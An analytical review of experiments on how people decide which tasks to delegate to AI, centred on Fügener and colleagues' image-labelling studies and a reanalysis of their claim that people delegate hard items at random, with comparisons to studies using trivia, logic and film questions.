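The researchers considered three reasons why people might delegate badly. People might not know which photographs they can label. They might know, but fail to think of a good rule for delegating. Or they might have a good rule but be unwilling to use the AI. The researchers designed the second experiment, with 453 new participants, to distinguish between these reasons.

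All participants now rated how certain they were about each photograph, from 1 (uncertain) to 4 (certain). The baseline group could delegate as before. A second group read an explanation of a rule to delegate every photograph they rated 1, 2 or 3 and label those they rated 4 themselves. In the third group, the software enforced this rule. These participants had no delegation button and knew in advance that the AI's label would count unless they gave a rating of 4.

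| Group | Share of photographs delegated | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Explaining the rule more than doubled delegation but raised accuracy only 1.9 points over the baseline, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Enforcing the rule raised accuracy by 2.7 points, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). Neither group's accuracy differed significantly from the 77 percent that the AI achieves alone.

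Compared with the baseline, people in these two groups delegated about 20 more photographs each and got two or three more right. So delegating too little was only a small part of what held them back.

The rule itself was reasonable. In the baseline group, people's accuracy on the photographs they kept rose steadily with their ratings:

| Rating | Accuracy on photographs kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43% |
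| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 | 87% |

An AI that is right 77 percent of the time falls between the last two levels, where the rule set its cutoff. The table also shows that people were twice as likely to be right when they felt certain as when they felt uncertain.

### The argument for missing metaknowledge

In Fügener and colleagues' experiment, people who received a good rule for delegating followed it fairly closely, but their delegation among the hard photographs still did not reliably increase with difficulty. The researchers therefore reject the explanation that people only lacked a good rule. On the fitted line for this group, about 60 percent of people delegated a photograph that only 20 percent can label, and about 50 percent delegated one that 65 percent can label. The slope (−0.230, standard error 0.182) was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

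The two manuscripts differ on this point. In the 2019 version, which counts 40 hard photographs instead of 41, the same slope is −0.337 with a standard error of 0.178. That is weak evidence that people who knew the rule did delegate the hardest photographs more often. For the baseline group, the slope is close to zero in both versions.

They also reject the idea that people were averse to using the AI. In all three groups, people more often delegated the photographs that seemed harder, as measured by lower average certainty. People also delegated far more once they knew a sensible way to do it, which would be odd if they disliked the AI.

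The remaining possibility is that people misjudged how difficult the photographs were. For the easier photographs, average certainty rose steeply with accuracy. In the baseline group, the fitted certainty rating rises from 3.0 for a photograph that 75 percent of people get right to 3.7 for one that 95 percent get right. For the hard photographs, it rises only from 2.8 for a photograph that 20 percent get right to 2.9 for one that 65 percent get right. The researchers conclude that people acted sensibly on a mistaken sense of their own ability. In a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they write that people neither lacked effort nor distrusted the AI but were bad at judging their own capabilities.

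The argument is good on its main point. If people delegate according to their confidence, and on average they are about as confident on very hard photographs as on fairly hard ones, then they will delegate both about equally often. The other two explanations cannot account for the similar confidence ratings, because people rated their certainty whether or not they had a rule to follow.

The case against aversion is weaker because it rules out a general dislike of the AI but not a milder preference for doing the work oneself, which fits several of the results. In the baseline group, a quarter of the participants delegated at most one photograph. Some people kept photographs they had rated 1, on which they were right 43 percent of the time, although they knew the AI averaged 77 percent.

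People in the enforced group also seem to have tried to keep their photographs. Their certainty ratings for hard photographs were about 0.4 points higher than in the baseline group, and Fügener and colleagues suggest that people may have reported more certainty than they felt to prevent automatic delegation. People who appreciated the AI's help would have had no reason to do that.

Participants' baseline delegation rates also varied, from zero to 68 percent, so a single explanation may not fit everyone. Fuegener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring User Heterogeneity in Human Delegation Behavior towards AI*, sorted participants in a similar task into four types that differed in how often they delegated, how accurately they assessed themselves and how well they performed.

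The AI may also account for part of the shortfall. If people in the enforced group had been right on 87 percent of the photographs they rated 4, as the baseline group was, and the AI had been right on 77 percent of the rest, the enforced group would have scored about 84 percent. It actually scored 77.5 percent.

The AI was probably right on fewer than 77 percent of the photographs that people doubted, because its errors overlapped with theirs. The 89.9 percent ceiling implies that it was right on only about 64 percent of the photographs that people got wrong. If it was right on two-thirds of the delegated photographs, the predicted score drops to about 80. Inflated ratings might explain much of the remaining gap, since they would include weaker answers among those rated 4.

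This is an estimate, because neither manuscript reports the AI's accuracy on the photographs that people delegated, but it suggests that better self-knowledge would not have recovered all the missing points. Fügener and colleagues state that delegating an item one cannot do never lowers performance, whatever the other party's abilities, but this is true only for items a person is sure to get wrong.

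### Blurred photographs

Inversion succeeded because the classifier's scores separated its right answers from its wrong ones. But the classifier had been trained on photographs from the same collection, and its scores might be less reliable on unfamiliar images. So in January 2021, the researchers repeated the first experiment with low-resolution versions of the photographs and about 300 new participants.

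The AI's accuracy fell to 54 percent. People working alone averaged 48.1 percent, and those who could delegate averaged 51.2 percent, though they delegated only 7.6 percent of the photographs. For delegation alone to explain the 3.1-point difference, the AI would have had to be about 40 points more accurate than people on the delegated photographs. It is more likely that part of the difference came from chance variation between the groups, and the difference was not significant at the 5 percent level.

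Inversion still worked, with the combination of AI and people outperforming either alone at every threshold below 0.95. It did best at a threshold of 0.50, scoring about 63 percent, nine points above the AI alone. Although the classifier had become much worse at labelling, its scores could still be used to identify many of the photographs that were better passed to people.

The blur's effect on people is harder to judge. Their accuracy was far below the 71.7 percent of 2018, but another group in early 2021, who saw the photographs at normal resolution and could delegate, averaged only 53.4 percent. Fügener and colleagues attribute the low scores of that period mainly to MTurk workers taking less care during the pandemic, so they do not compare their 2021 results directly with the earlier ones.

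### Participants, task and the age of the classifier

The researchers recruited only MTurk workers with at least 90 percent positive reviews and excluded anyone who had taken part in their earlier studies. Even so, the lowest score in the baseline group of the second experiment was 16 percent, not far above the 10 percent expected from guessing. But carelessness does not easily explain why people delegated so little, because pressing the delegation button takes less effort than comparing a photograph with 130 examples.

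The stakes were low. Participants who improved their score by ten photographs earned an extra 50 cents. Fügener and colleagues rely only on differences between groups and make no claim about how much people would delegate elsewhere. They suggest further study of high-stakes decisions and dedicated workers.

The researchers chose a task that needs no training because they expected the results to carry over to specialised work, though they accept that the results could be stronger or weaker there. They doubt that experts know their own limits better, citing earlier studies in which training improved metaknowledge only slightly and trained experts sometimes had less of it than novices. Feedback made little difference in their own further experiments.

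The classifier is now a decade old, and several of the results depend on it. The 87 percent under inversion and the 89.9 percent ceiling are specific to this AI and these people. If a classifier labelled 95 of the 100 photographs correctly, people could correct at most five errors. The advice to keep photographs rated 4 would then be wrong, because people were right on only 87 percent of those. They would do better to delegate nearly everything. A more accurate AI might also change how much people delegate, since they knew the AI's accuracy when they decided.

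How closely people's ratings match their accuracy depends much less on the classifier. Participants never saw its labels in these two experiments, so the labels could not have affected how sure they felt about a particular photograph. If people are almost as certain about photographs that most people get wrong as about moderately hard ones, a different classifier will not help them tell the two apart.

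## What "random" delegation on hard items means in the data

In 2019, Fügener and colleagues wrote that people "delegate randomly if images are hard". Taken literally, this means that each person chose which hard photographs to delegate as if at random. The published regressions show only that delegation stops rising with difficulty once a photograph is hard enough. Random choice would produce that pattern, but so would other kinds of behaviour, including some sensible ones.

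### Delegation rises and then levels off

In the first experiment, delegation rises as photographs get harder and then stays near 18 percent. The researchers fitted separate lines to the easy and hard photographs. The lines did not have to meet, but their calculated values at the 70 percent boundary are close, at 18.2 and 18.9 percent. A single curve that rises and then flattens would probably describe the data about as well, so there is little reason to think that people switch to a different way of deciding for hard photographs. Average certainty in the second experiment levels off in the same way.

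People do tell hard photographs from easy ones, but they fail to separate the hard from the very hard. The lines and the overall averages are consistent only if people working alone label about 48 percent of the hard photographs correctly and about 88 percent of the easy ones. At those averages, the calculated delegation rates are 18 percent for hard photographs and 8 percent for easy ones.

### Chance would scatter the rates less

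If everyone delegated hard photographs by chance, the rates for individual photographs would still differ a little, because only 154 people made each decision. With an 18 percent chance of delegating, the standard deviation would be √(0.18 × 0.82 / 154), or about 3 percentage points. The scatter that Fügener and colleagues report around the line is three times as large, and the second experiment gives similar results:

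| Group | Average delegation of hard photographs (calculated) | Scatter expected from chance (calculated) | Scatter reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 18% | 3.1 points | 9.0 points |
| Second experiment, baseline | 21% | 3.3 points | 10.5 points |
| Rule explained | 54% | 4.0 points | 15.8 points |
| Rule enforced | 52% | 4.1 points | 15.7 points |

Differences between people can't explain the excess. If some people delegate often and others rarely, but each picks photographs at random, the rates for individual photographs vary slightly less than the table allows. So people must agree to some extent on which hard photographs to delegate, but their shared reasons have little to do with how many people get the photograph right.

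The most likely shared reason is how hard a photograph looks. Average certainty also varies among the hard photographs, with a scatter of 0.33 in the baseline group, whereas chance could produce no more than about 0.12 on a four-point scale with 150 people. A clear picture of a dog might look easy to nearly everyone even if most choose the wrong breed, and a small, half-hidden object might look hard even if most people identify it.

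Fügener and colleagues give no regression for their finding that delegation follows certainty, but a rough calculation for the group that received the rule supports it. Among the easy photographs, delegation rises by about 46 points for each one-point drop in average certainty. If the same ratio held for the hard photographs, their scatter in certainty (0.40) would produce a scatter in delegation of about 18 points, close to the 15.8 in the table. These people acted fairly consistently on a misleading impression, so their choices were not simply random.

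The agreement would be easy to check because the two experiments showed the same photographs to different people. If it exists, the hard photographs that people delegated often in one experiment should also have high delegation rates in the other. Neither manuscript reports that correlation.

### How flat the line is

The standard error of the slope for the hard photographs gives a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.24. At the lower end, delegation would rise from about 15 percent for a photograph that 65 percent of people can label to 23 percent for one that only 20 percent can label. At the upper end, it would fall from 22 percent to 12 percent between the same two photographs.

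More participants would hardly narrow the interval. Most of the scatter comes from differences between photographs, so even an unlimited number of people would only reduce the standard error from 0.104 to about 0.098. Halving the standard error would take about four times as many hard photographs. When the team repeated the study in early 2021, they again found no detectable relationship between certainty and accuracy on hard photographs. The slope was 0.099 (standard error 0.179) for people without feedback and 0.182 (0.134) for people who received it. These repetitions add limited evidence because they used the same 41 photographs, and if a few of those are unusually deceptive, they would flatten the slope every time.

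The result also depends somewhat on how the researchers measure difficulty. The two manuscripts divide the photographs slightly differently, apparently because they take difficulty from different sets of answers, and all three slopes for hard photographs are more negative in the 2019 version:

| Group | Slope, 2019 manuscript | Slope, revised manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.113 | −0.041 |
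| Rule explained | −0.337 | −0.230 |
| Rule enforced | −0.211 | −0.131 |

The 2019 measure of difficulty also predicts the delegation of easy photographs better, so it isn't obviously the worse measure. Neither measure shows a clear relationship between difficulty and delegation for hard photographs, but the evidence that the slopes are zero is weaker than the word "random" suggests.

The split at 70 percent is also a choice. Moving it to people's exact average accuracy of 71.7 percent would change nothing, since no photograph falls between the two. Moving it to 60 or 80 percent might change the result, and fitting a curve would avoid the need for a split. The standard errors imply that accuracy varies about twice as much among the hard photographs as among the easy ones, where the relationship is clear, so a narrow range of difficulty does not explain the flat line for hard photographs.

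### The level costs more than the slope

A flat line can reflect correct delegation. If an AI is more likely than the person to be right on every hard item, the person should delegate them all, and the delegation rate for those items would be 100 percent however hard they were.

It's possible to work out roughly what the flat line cost. Suppose the AI has the same accuracy *q* on each of *n* hard photographs, people's accuracy averages *p̄* with variance Var(*p*), and the delegation line has average height *d̄* and slope *b*. If the people who delegate a photograph are no better or worse at it than the others, delegation adds this many right answers:

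Gain = *n* × *d̄* × (*q* − *p̄*) − *n* × *b* × Var(*p*)

The height of the line affects only the first term, and its slope affects only the second. With 41 photographs and a calculated variance of 0.018, a slope as steep as the one for easy photographs would have added 0.4 right answers per person on the 100-photograph test. This is all that people lost by failing to tell hard photographs from very hard ones.

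People lost more right answers by delegating too rarely. Raising delegation of hard photographs from 18 to 100 percent would have added about 10 right answers if the AI were right on 77 percent of them. Someone who knew only the AI's overall accuracy could reasonably expect that gain. Even after reading the rule, people delegated only 54 percent of hard photographs, because they rated themselves certain about the rest or ignored the rule.

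The gain of 10 is too optimistic, however, because the AI also did worse on the hard photographs.

### Where the AI fails too

Neither manuscript reports the AI's accuracy on hard photographs, but it can be estimated from other figures. People were right on about 56 percent of the 23 photographs that the AI got wrong. Since people average 88 percent on easy photographs and 48 percent on hard ones, about 18 of the AI's errors must have been on hard photographs and 5 on easy ones. That would make the AI right on about 56 percent of the hard photographs and 92 percent of the easy ones.

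This estimate assumes that the hard photographs the AI got wrong were about as hard for people as the other hard photographs. If people were right on only 40 percent of those the AI got wrong, the AI's estimated accuracy on hard photographs rises to about 63 percent.

On these figures, someone who kept every easy photograph and delegated every hard one would score between 75 and 78. Someone who delegated all 100 would score 77. A person who knew exactly how difficult each photograph was for other people, and nothing else, could therefore do little better than leave everything to the AI. The shortfall in accuracy is weak evidence of poor self-knowledge, because most of it would remain if people judged average difficulty perfectly. (The flat certainty ratings are separate evidence and don't depend on the AI.)

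To get near the best possible score of 89.9, people would have to know which photographs they themselves can label, including ones most others can't. The share of people who delegate each photograph shows very little about whether they know this.

### What averages over people can hide

Suppose 100 people see each of two hard photographs:

| Photograph | People who would be right | Of these, delegate | People who would be wrong | Of these, delegate | Delegation rate |
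|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 3 | 40 | 15 | 18% |
| B | 20 | 1 | 80 | 17 | 18% |

Photograph B is much harder than photograph A, yet people delegate both equally often, so the line through the two rates is flat. Delegation in this example is still far from random, since 32 of the 36 people who delegated B would have been wrong about it. Its fault is that people who are wrong about B doubt themselves less than people who are wrong about A, and most of them answer B themselves.

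A flat line can hide individual judgement even without that difference between photographs. Suppose that on every hard photograph, a share *g* of the people who would be right delegate, and a share *h* of those who would be wrong do. If a share *p* of people would be right, the delegation rate is *h* + (*g* − *h*) × *p*, so the slope of the line is *g* − *h*. A slope of exactly zero would then mean that both groups delegate equally often. But the interval around the published slope extends to −0.18, where about 27 percent of the people who would be wrong delegate, compared with 9 percent of those who would be right, so the result can't exclude a threefold difference.

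The baseline slope for certainty is 0.249 with a standard error of 0.384, which is likewise compatible with people being a full point more certain when they are right than when they are wrong.

One experiment suggests that people do have some individual judgement. Fügener and colleagues describe it in their 2019 manuscript but leave it out of the revised version. The 604 participants labelled 50 photographs alone, and then some of them could delegate during the next 50. Among those who received no feedback, the option to delegate raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2), from 71.1 to 76.5 percent, although people delegated only 19 percent of the photographs.

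For delegation alone to produce that gain, the AI would have to be about 29 points more accurate than people on the photographs they delegated. Delegating the same number at random would have gained about 1 point. Choosing them by average difficulty would have gained 1 or 2, if the estimates of the AI's accuracy on easy and hard photographs are roughly right. The rest of the gain suggests that people delegated photographs they personally could not label, though they may also have labelled the remaining ones more carefully.

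The first experiment gives a weaker hint in the same direction. Accuracy on the photographs people kept was 74.9 percent, compared with the roughly 73.0 percent expected if the people who delegated each photograph had been typical of everyone who saw it. But this 2-point gap between groups of about 150 people could be chance, and the overall gain from delegation was smaller than in the 604-person study.

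### The analysis that would settle it

To find out whether people delegate the hard items they would get wrong, a researcher has to compare people who face the same item, using each person's own answer even when they delegate. A regression could then predict delegation from the person's own error, with separate terms for each photograph and each person. If people who would be wrong on a hard photograph delegate it no more often than people who would be right, "random" is a fair description. If they delegate it more often, they have some self-knowledge that the flat line doesn't show. Adding confidence ratings would show whether doubt accounts for the difference.

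In the first experiment, people never labelled the photographs they delegated, so the comparison can't be made there. It may be possible for the group with the enforced rule, because those 146 people seem to have given both a label and a certainty rating for all 100 photographs. They rated themselves certain on about 48 percent of the hard photographs, which is also the share that people can label correctly. If those had been the photographs they got right, the group's calculated score would have been roughly 85, compared with its actual 77.5. Their judgement was therefore well short of perfect, but the individual answers would show whether it was better than chance. If people exaggerated their ratings, their judgement would look worse than it was.

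*Knowing (Not) to Know* measured people's errors even on the cases they delegated. Participants first decided which cases to pass to the AI and then made a prediction for every case, so delegating saved no time. However, each of the 149 estate agents priced only four apartments from a pool of 200, so on average three agents saw each apartment, too few to compare agents on the same one. Predictions for delegated cases also had no effect on the bonus. If participants took less care over these predictions, their larger errors would make their delegation look wiser than it was.

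No one appears to have published a reanalysis of the individual answers from the original experiments, and the original team ran the repetitions with the same photographs. The team's later work may already contain suitable data. Taudien, Fuegener and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Users’ Mental Models for Delegation to AI*, describe an experiment with 560 participants on what information to give people about an AI. *Enhancing AI Use* seems to report the same experiment in full. It analyses 56,000 individual decisions, and participants in its main experiment seem to have labelled each photograph before deciding whether to delegate it.

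In the group that saw no extra information, people delegated 19.5 percent of the photographs. The paper's regressions, which have separate terms for people and photographs, imply a chance of only about 11 percent for a typical person and a typical photograph. The average is higher because a minority of people or photographs have much higher rates. The regressions in the online appendix predict delegation from the information people saw and from traits such as trust in AI. Replacing these predictors with whether the person's own label was wrong, and running the model on the hard photographs alone, would test the claim that people delegate hard photographs at random.

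## Experiments with other tasks and newer AI systems

The flat line for hard photographs is based on only 41 pictures. If it reflects how people judge themselves in general, it should also appear when they check grammar, solve logic puzzles or answer trivia questions. An experiment can show this only if people decide whether to delegate each item separately, before seeing the AI's answer, and the researchers know how hard each item is. Few experiments meet all these conditions, but many of the others still test whether people who doubt themselves delegate more, and whether they delegate enough.

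### Doubting oneself and trusting the AI

People delegate more when they think they have done badly. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021), 149 people at a German university had five minutes to solve ten visual logic puzzles. Each person then decided whether their own answers or an agent's would count. For about half of them the agent was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The researchers picked one puzzle at random and paid a third participant if the answer that counted was right. Afterwards, people guessed how many mistakes they had made and won 5 euros if they were exactly right.

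Each extra mistake people thought they had made raised their odds of delegating by about 50 percent. Whether the agent was human or artificial made no detectable difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that people judge their own performance realistically, but this seems generous. On the fitted line, someone who made no mistakes guesses that they made about three, and someone who got all ten wrong guesses about seven. Five more real mistakes go with only two more guessed ones, which a little more than doubles the odds of delegating.

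People guessed their number of mistakes after choosing whether to delegate, so some may have guessed higher to justify their choice, though the prize gave them a reason not to. They also made a single choice for all ten puzzles, so the experiment shows that weaker solvers delegate more often, but not whether people can tell which puzzles they got wrong.

Biswas and colleagues let 240 adults in the United States choose item by item whether to use an AI. The participants judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned a day of travel and answered questions about pictures. Each task had ten items, which makes 7,200 decisions. The AI followed a script and was right on 30 percent of the grammar items, 60 percent of the travel items and 90 percent of the picture questions. On screen, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and they seem to have learned the AI's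 answer only from the feedback afterwards. This is delegating by the definitions used here, although the paper describes the choice as accepting or rejecting the AI's output.

After every item, people rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were in their own ability to do the task and how likely the AI was to be right next time. In a statistical model that includes both ratings, a 10-point rise in belief in the AI raises the odds of delegating the next item by about 21 percent, and a 10-point rise in self-confidence lowers them by about 14 percent. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people delegate mainly according to what they believe about the AI. But the two effects are similar in size, with coefficients of 1.92 and −1.54 and standard errors of about 0.33 each, so it's hard to say that either rating matters more.

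The two effects are similar in size and opposite in direction, as one would expect if people compare the AI with themselves. They are harder to reconcile with the view in *Knowing (Not) to Know* that people mainly consider whether their own ability is sufficient. But this evidence is only correlational.

Participants were also slow to change those beliefs. Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 60 percent of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had seen ten of its answers. After one wrong answer, Bayes' rule (the standard rule for how much evidence should change a belief) lowers the estimate by 0.6/11, or about 5.5 percentage points. On average, participants changed their estimates by about half as much as the rule required.

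People also seemed to carry beliefs from one task to the next. Those who ended a task with a belief 10 points higher started the next one about 3 points higher. This may partly reflect some people being optimistic about AI in every task, because the relationship almost disappears in within-person comparisons (0.04, standard error 0.05). Those comparisons are a weak test, however, because each person made only two transitions between tasks.

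The grammar task shows how much good delegation depends on judging the AI's accuracy correctly. There were only two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right half the time, and the AI did worse than that. People should have judged every sentence themselves, even when they had no idea of the answer. They delegated less in grammar than in the other tasks, so they noticed large differences in the AI's accuracy between tasks.

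The experiment does not show whether people noticed differences between items. They rated their confidence in the task as a whole before each item appeared, so their ratings could not reflect whether the next sentence was hard or easy. The experiment also did not measure how hard each item was.

Spitzer and Holstein (2026), in *Believing vs. Achieving*, did collect ratings for individual items. In an income classification task, 240 participants either solved each case themselves or delegated it to an AI. They rated their own ability and the AI's before starting, and then again for each case. Participants' general opinion of their own ability strongly influenced how they rated themselves on particular cases. Their opinion of the AI was less stable, and they tended to rate it as more capable on individual cases than in general.

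These case-by-case impressions affected what people delegated more than they affected how well people and the AI did together. That resembles the result for photographs, where people acted on their impressions but the impressions were poor guides to who would be right. It also suggests one way people could overlook hard items. If someone's rating for each case stays close to their overall opinion of themselves, it can't vary much with the difficulty of the case. Spitzer and Holstein describe their study as exploratory, and three of their four groups received extra information about the data or the AI, so this explanation needs a direct test.

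### Keeping work that a machine does perfectly

People also delegate too little for reasons other than poor self-knowledge. Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Offloading under cognitive load*, gave 52 students a task in which they could learn their own limits and, in one experiment, knew that the machine was flawless. Each trial showed 19 objects on a screen, six of them highlighted as targets, and the student chose how many targets to follow. The objects then turned the same colour and moved for 11 seconds, after which the student tried to click on the chosen ones. Each correct click earned a point and each wrong one lost a point.

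Students first did 25 trials alone, then 50 with a computer partner that tracked whatever targets they left. In the first experiment, 26 students chose an average of 3.42 targets when alone and 2.68 with the computer. The computer never made a mistake, so a student who left it all six targets would have had a perfect score every time. In the second experiment, the researchers told another 26 students this beforehand, but they too handed over only part of the work.

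Wahn and colleagues thought that students might not want to sit idle, or might feel that the experimenter expected them to do something. In *A bonus task boosts people's willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm*, Wahn and Schmitz (2024) therefore let 78 new students work on a mental rotation puzzle on paper if they left all six targets to the computer. Students handed over more targets when they had this option, whether or not it paid extra, and also when they knew how good the computer was.

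The puzzle addressed both idleness and the sense of obligation, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them had kept students from delegating. Only the sense of obligation applies easily to the photograph task, because someone who delegated a photograph could move straight on to the next one, while a student who delegated every target had to watch the screen for 11 seconds.

Since the targets were interchangeable, these experiments measure how much people hand over, not which items they choose. Wahn and Schmitz also note that their computer partner was a simple algorithm that could not learn, and they make no claims about more advanced AI. The experiments show that people may keep work even when they have good reason to think a machine would do it better. This supports the suspicion that some participants in the image experiments preferred to label photographs themselves.

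### Quiz experts and their AI teammates

The participants in all these experiments were students or members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks for modest pay. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 23 experienced trivia players, some of whom had appeared on national game shows. In 24 matches, they teamed up with 16 AI agents, which entrants in an open competition had built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30 to 80 percent, and players had to work out for themselves which were good.

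Each match alternated between two kinds of question. In the first, a moderator read out clues that got gradually easier, and the first player to buzz answered for the team. A correct answer earned 10 points. A wrong answer given before the question ended lost the team 5 points and shut all its players out of that question. AI teammates could buzz by themselves, but a team could mute an AI for the rest of the game. One AI buzzed and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team muted it immediately.

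Leaving an AI unmuted is a form of delegation, because the team lets it answer without seeing the answer first. Teams made 387 such decisions. They mainly went by the AI's recent accuracy, and they muted up to 30 percent more on topics where the AIs were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams scored more per game than they would have by leaving their AIs unmuted. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and lost points its AIs would have earned. Together, the teams captured 79 percent of the gain possible with advance knowledge of how every question would go.

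Only 9 percent of mutings came at the best possible moment. Another 73 percent came too late, after the AI may already have cost the team points, and 18 percent came too early, by almost ten questions on average. The late ones don't necessarily show too much trust. A team has to see an AI fail before it has grounds to mute it, so it will nearly always act later than someone with perfect foresight. Muting early was the costlier mistake in terms of questions lost. (The paper also says that the average muting came 3.4 questions early, which doesn't fit these shares: the early mutings alone would move the average by only 0.18 × 9.8, or about 1.8 questions.)

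Muting the AI lasts for the rest of a game, so the decision depends on a team's judgement of the AI in general. A team could not keep the questions it knew and delegate the others. The results are therefore better evidence about how quickly experts learn an AI's overall quality than about selective delegation.

The second kind of question tested how teams used advice. The team agreed on an answer, saw its two AI teammates' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

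| Whose answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Team before seeing the AIs' answers | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| At least one of the team and its AIs | 81.2% |
| Team after seeing the AIs' answers | 81.7% |

The final score is slightly above 81.2 percent because discussion sometimes led to a correct answer that nobody had proposed. The teams gained nearly all the possible benefit of working with the AIs, whereas people who could delegate photographs gained about 2 of 18 possible points. Much of the difference is probably because the teams saw the AIs' answers, since a trivia expert can often recognise a name they failed to recall.

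The experts acted on their doubts. They had no answer, or little confidence in one, on about half of the questions, and on those questions they took an AI's answer 96 percent of the time. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer in only about 4 percent of cases and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in under 2 percent.

The teams' main weakness was false confirmation. When one AI repeated a team's mistake and the other had the right answer, the team kept its mistake more than 60 percent of the time. Nothing prompts anyone to doubt such an answer, as with photographs that look easy but that most people mislabel.

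Being good at trivia did not make teams good at using AI. Some strong teams ignored the AI's correct answers too often, and some weak teams accepted its wrong answers too often. In *Know Thyself*, Taudien, Walzner and colleagues (2024) found a related pattern in an exploratory experiment on AI advice with 51 people. People who performed better on their own needed higher metacognitive efficiency (how fully confidence reflects the information a person has) to improve with the AI's advice.

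One reason to expect this is that someone who is right 60 percent of the time can improve by always following an AI that is right 77 percent of the time, even without knowing which of their own answers are wrong. Someone who is right 85 percent of the time would do worse by always following it, and can gain only by following it on the items they would get wrong. However, the study had only 51 participants and did not let them delegate, so it is only weak evidence that skilled people need better self-knowledge to delegate well.

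### How an AI's answer changes confidence

Working with an AI can also change people's confidence, which the discussion so far has treated as something they bring to an item. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test. Each problem appeared next to a ChatGPT window, and people had to send ChatGPT at least one message before answering. They rated their confidence in each answer and estimated their total score at the end.

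Participants using ChatGPT got about 13 problems right, three more than people in an earlier study who solved the same problems without AI. But they overestimated their score by about four. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately. In the earlier study, the people who did worst overestimated themselves most (the Dunning–Kruger effect), but this pattern disappeared among the ChatGPT users. The results held in a second study of 452 people, in which participants were paid for accurate self-assessment and the study had its own comparison group without AI.

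*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on what happens when the AI is wrong. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. Some could also ask a language model, and the researchers chose questions that this model nearly always got wrong.

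In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 percent of the questions, and people who could ask the model declined 6 percent. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers recorded earlier. In the repeat, the share of "I don't know" answers was 44 percent without AI and 3 percent with it. In a later experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, the share was 35 percent without AI and 1 percent with it.

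One of the experiments also measured confidence. Without AI, people's average confidence was 30 out of 100 and they got 28 percent of the questions right. With AI, their average confidence was 76 and they got 10 percent right. So some people must have given up correct answers, or answers they could have worked out, for the AI's wrong ones.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. A simpler explanation is that people believed the AI. A lower threshold alone would have led people to give more answers they were unsure of, and average confidence should not have more than doubled. The researchers leave open whether trust in the AI causes the effect.

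It was not obviously foolish for participants to believe the AI. They had no information about its accuracy, and the newer models that the researchers tried often answered the questions correctly, except for one question that they all got wrong. The experiments show how people react when an AI is wrong, but outside the laboratory, believing the AI might often have led to a correct answer.

Financial incentives helped a little. In three experiments, some people earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only when they were more likely to be right than wrong. When every question included a reminder of this, "I don't know" answers rose from 32 to 41 percent without AI and from 2 to 8 percent with it. People also asked the AI slightly less often. At the reported averages, people without AI still lost about 3 cents over the six questions,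 and people with AI lost about 36 cents.

These film questions are an extreme case of items that are hard for the person and even harder for the AI. People had good reason to doubt their unaided answers, but turning to the AI made them less accurate. The theory predicts this when the AI's accuracy falls faster than the person's as items get harder.

The confidence relevant to delegation is how likely people think they are to be right without the AI. Neither study measured this for each item among people who had an AI available. Fernandes and colleagues asked about performance without AI only in a general questionnaire, and for each problem they asked how confident people were in answers given with ChatGPT's help. Marcoccia and colleagues asked how sure people were of an answer that the AI may have supplied. People may also come to mistake the AI's knowledge for their own. Marcoccia and colleagues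 cite earlier research in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. Someone who made the same mistake with an AI might later keep items for themselves that they can't do alone.

### What other tasks can show about hard items

People may respond differently to difficulty that varies between tasks and difficulty that varies between items of one task. *Navigating Task Delegation in Human-Automation Teams* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proposes that difficulty affects the use of automation through two known biases, people's tendencies to rate themselves above average on easy tasks and below average on hard ones. The second bias would make them rely too much on automation when a whole task is hard. The flat line for photographs is compatible with that, because it concerns people who fail to tell hard items from very hard ones within the same task.

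| Study | Task and people | Choice | Difficulty of each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feier and colleagues | Logic puzzles, 149 | Delegation, once for all ten puzzles | Not part of the analysis |
| Biswas and colleagues | Grammar, travel and picture questions, 240 | Delegation, item by item | No measure |
| Spitzer and Holstein | Income classification, 240 | Delegation, item by item | People's own ratings of their ability |
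| Wahn and colleagues; Wahn and Schmitz | Tracking objects, 52 and 78 | Delegation of any number of targets | Targets interchangeable |
| Gor and colleagues, muting | Trivia, 23 experts | Delegation for the rest of a game | Irrelevant to the choice |
| Gor and colleagues, advice | Trivia, 23 experts | Advice | Accuracy of people and AIs on each question |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Law-school logic problems, 246 and 452 | Advice | Obtainable from people who solved the same problems without AI |
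| Marcoccia and colleagues | Film questions, 3,132 | Advice | All six hard, with results averaged across them |

In the delegation studies that measured people's opinions of themselves and the AI, people delegated more when they thought less of their own ability or more of the AI's. The findings are more mixed on whether people delegate too little. Students tracking objects kept work that a perfect machine could have done, but most quiz teams left a poor AI switched on for too long.

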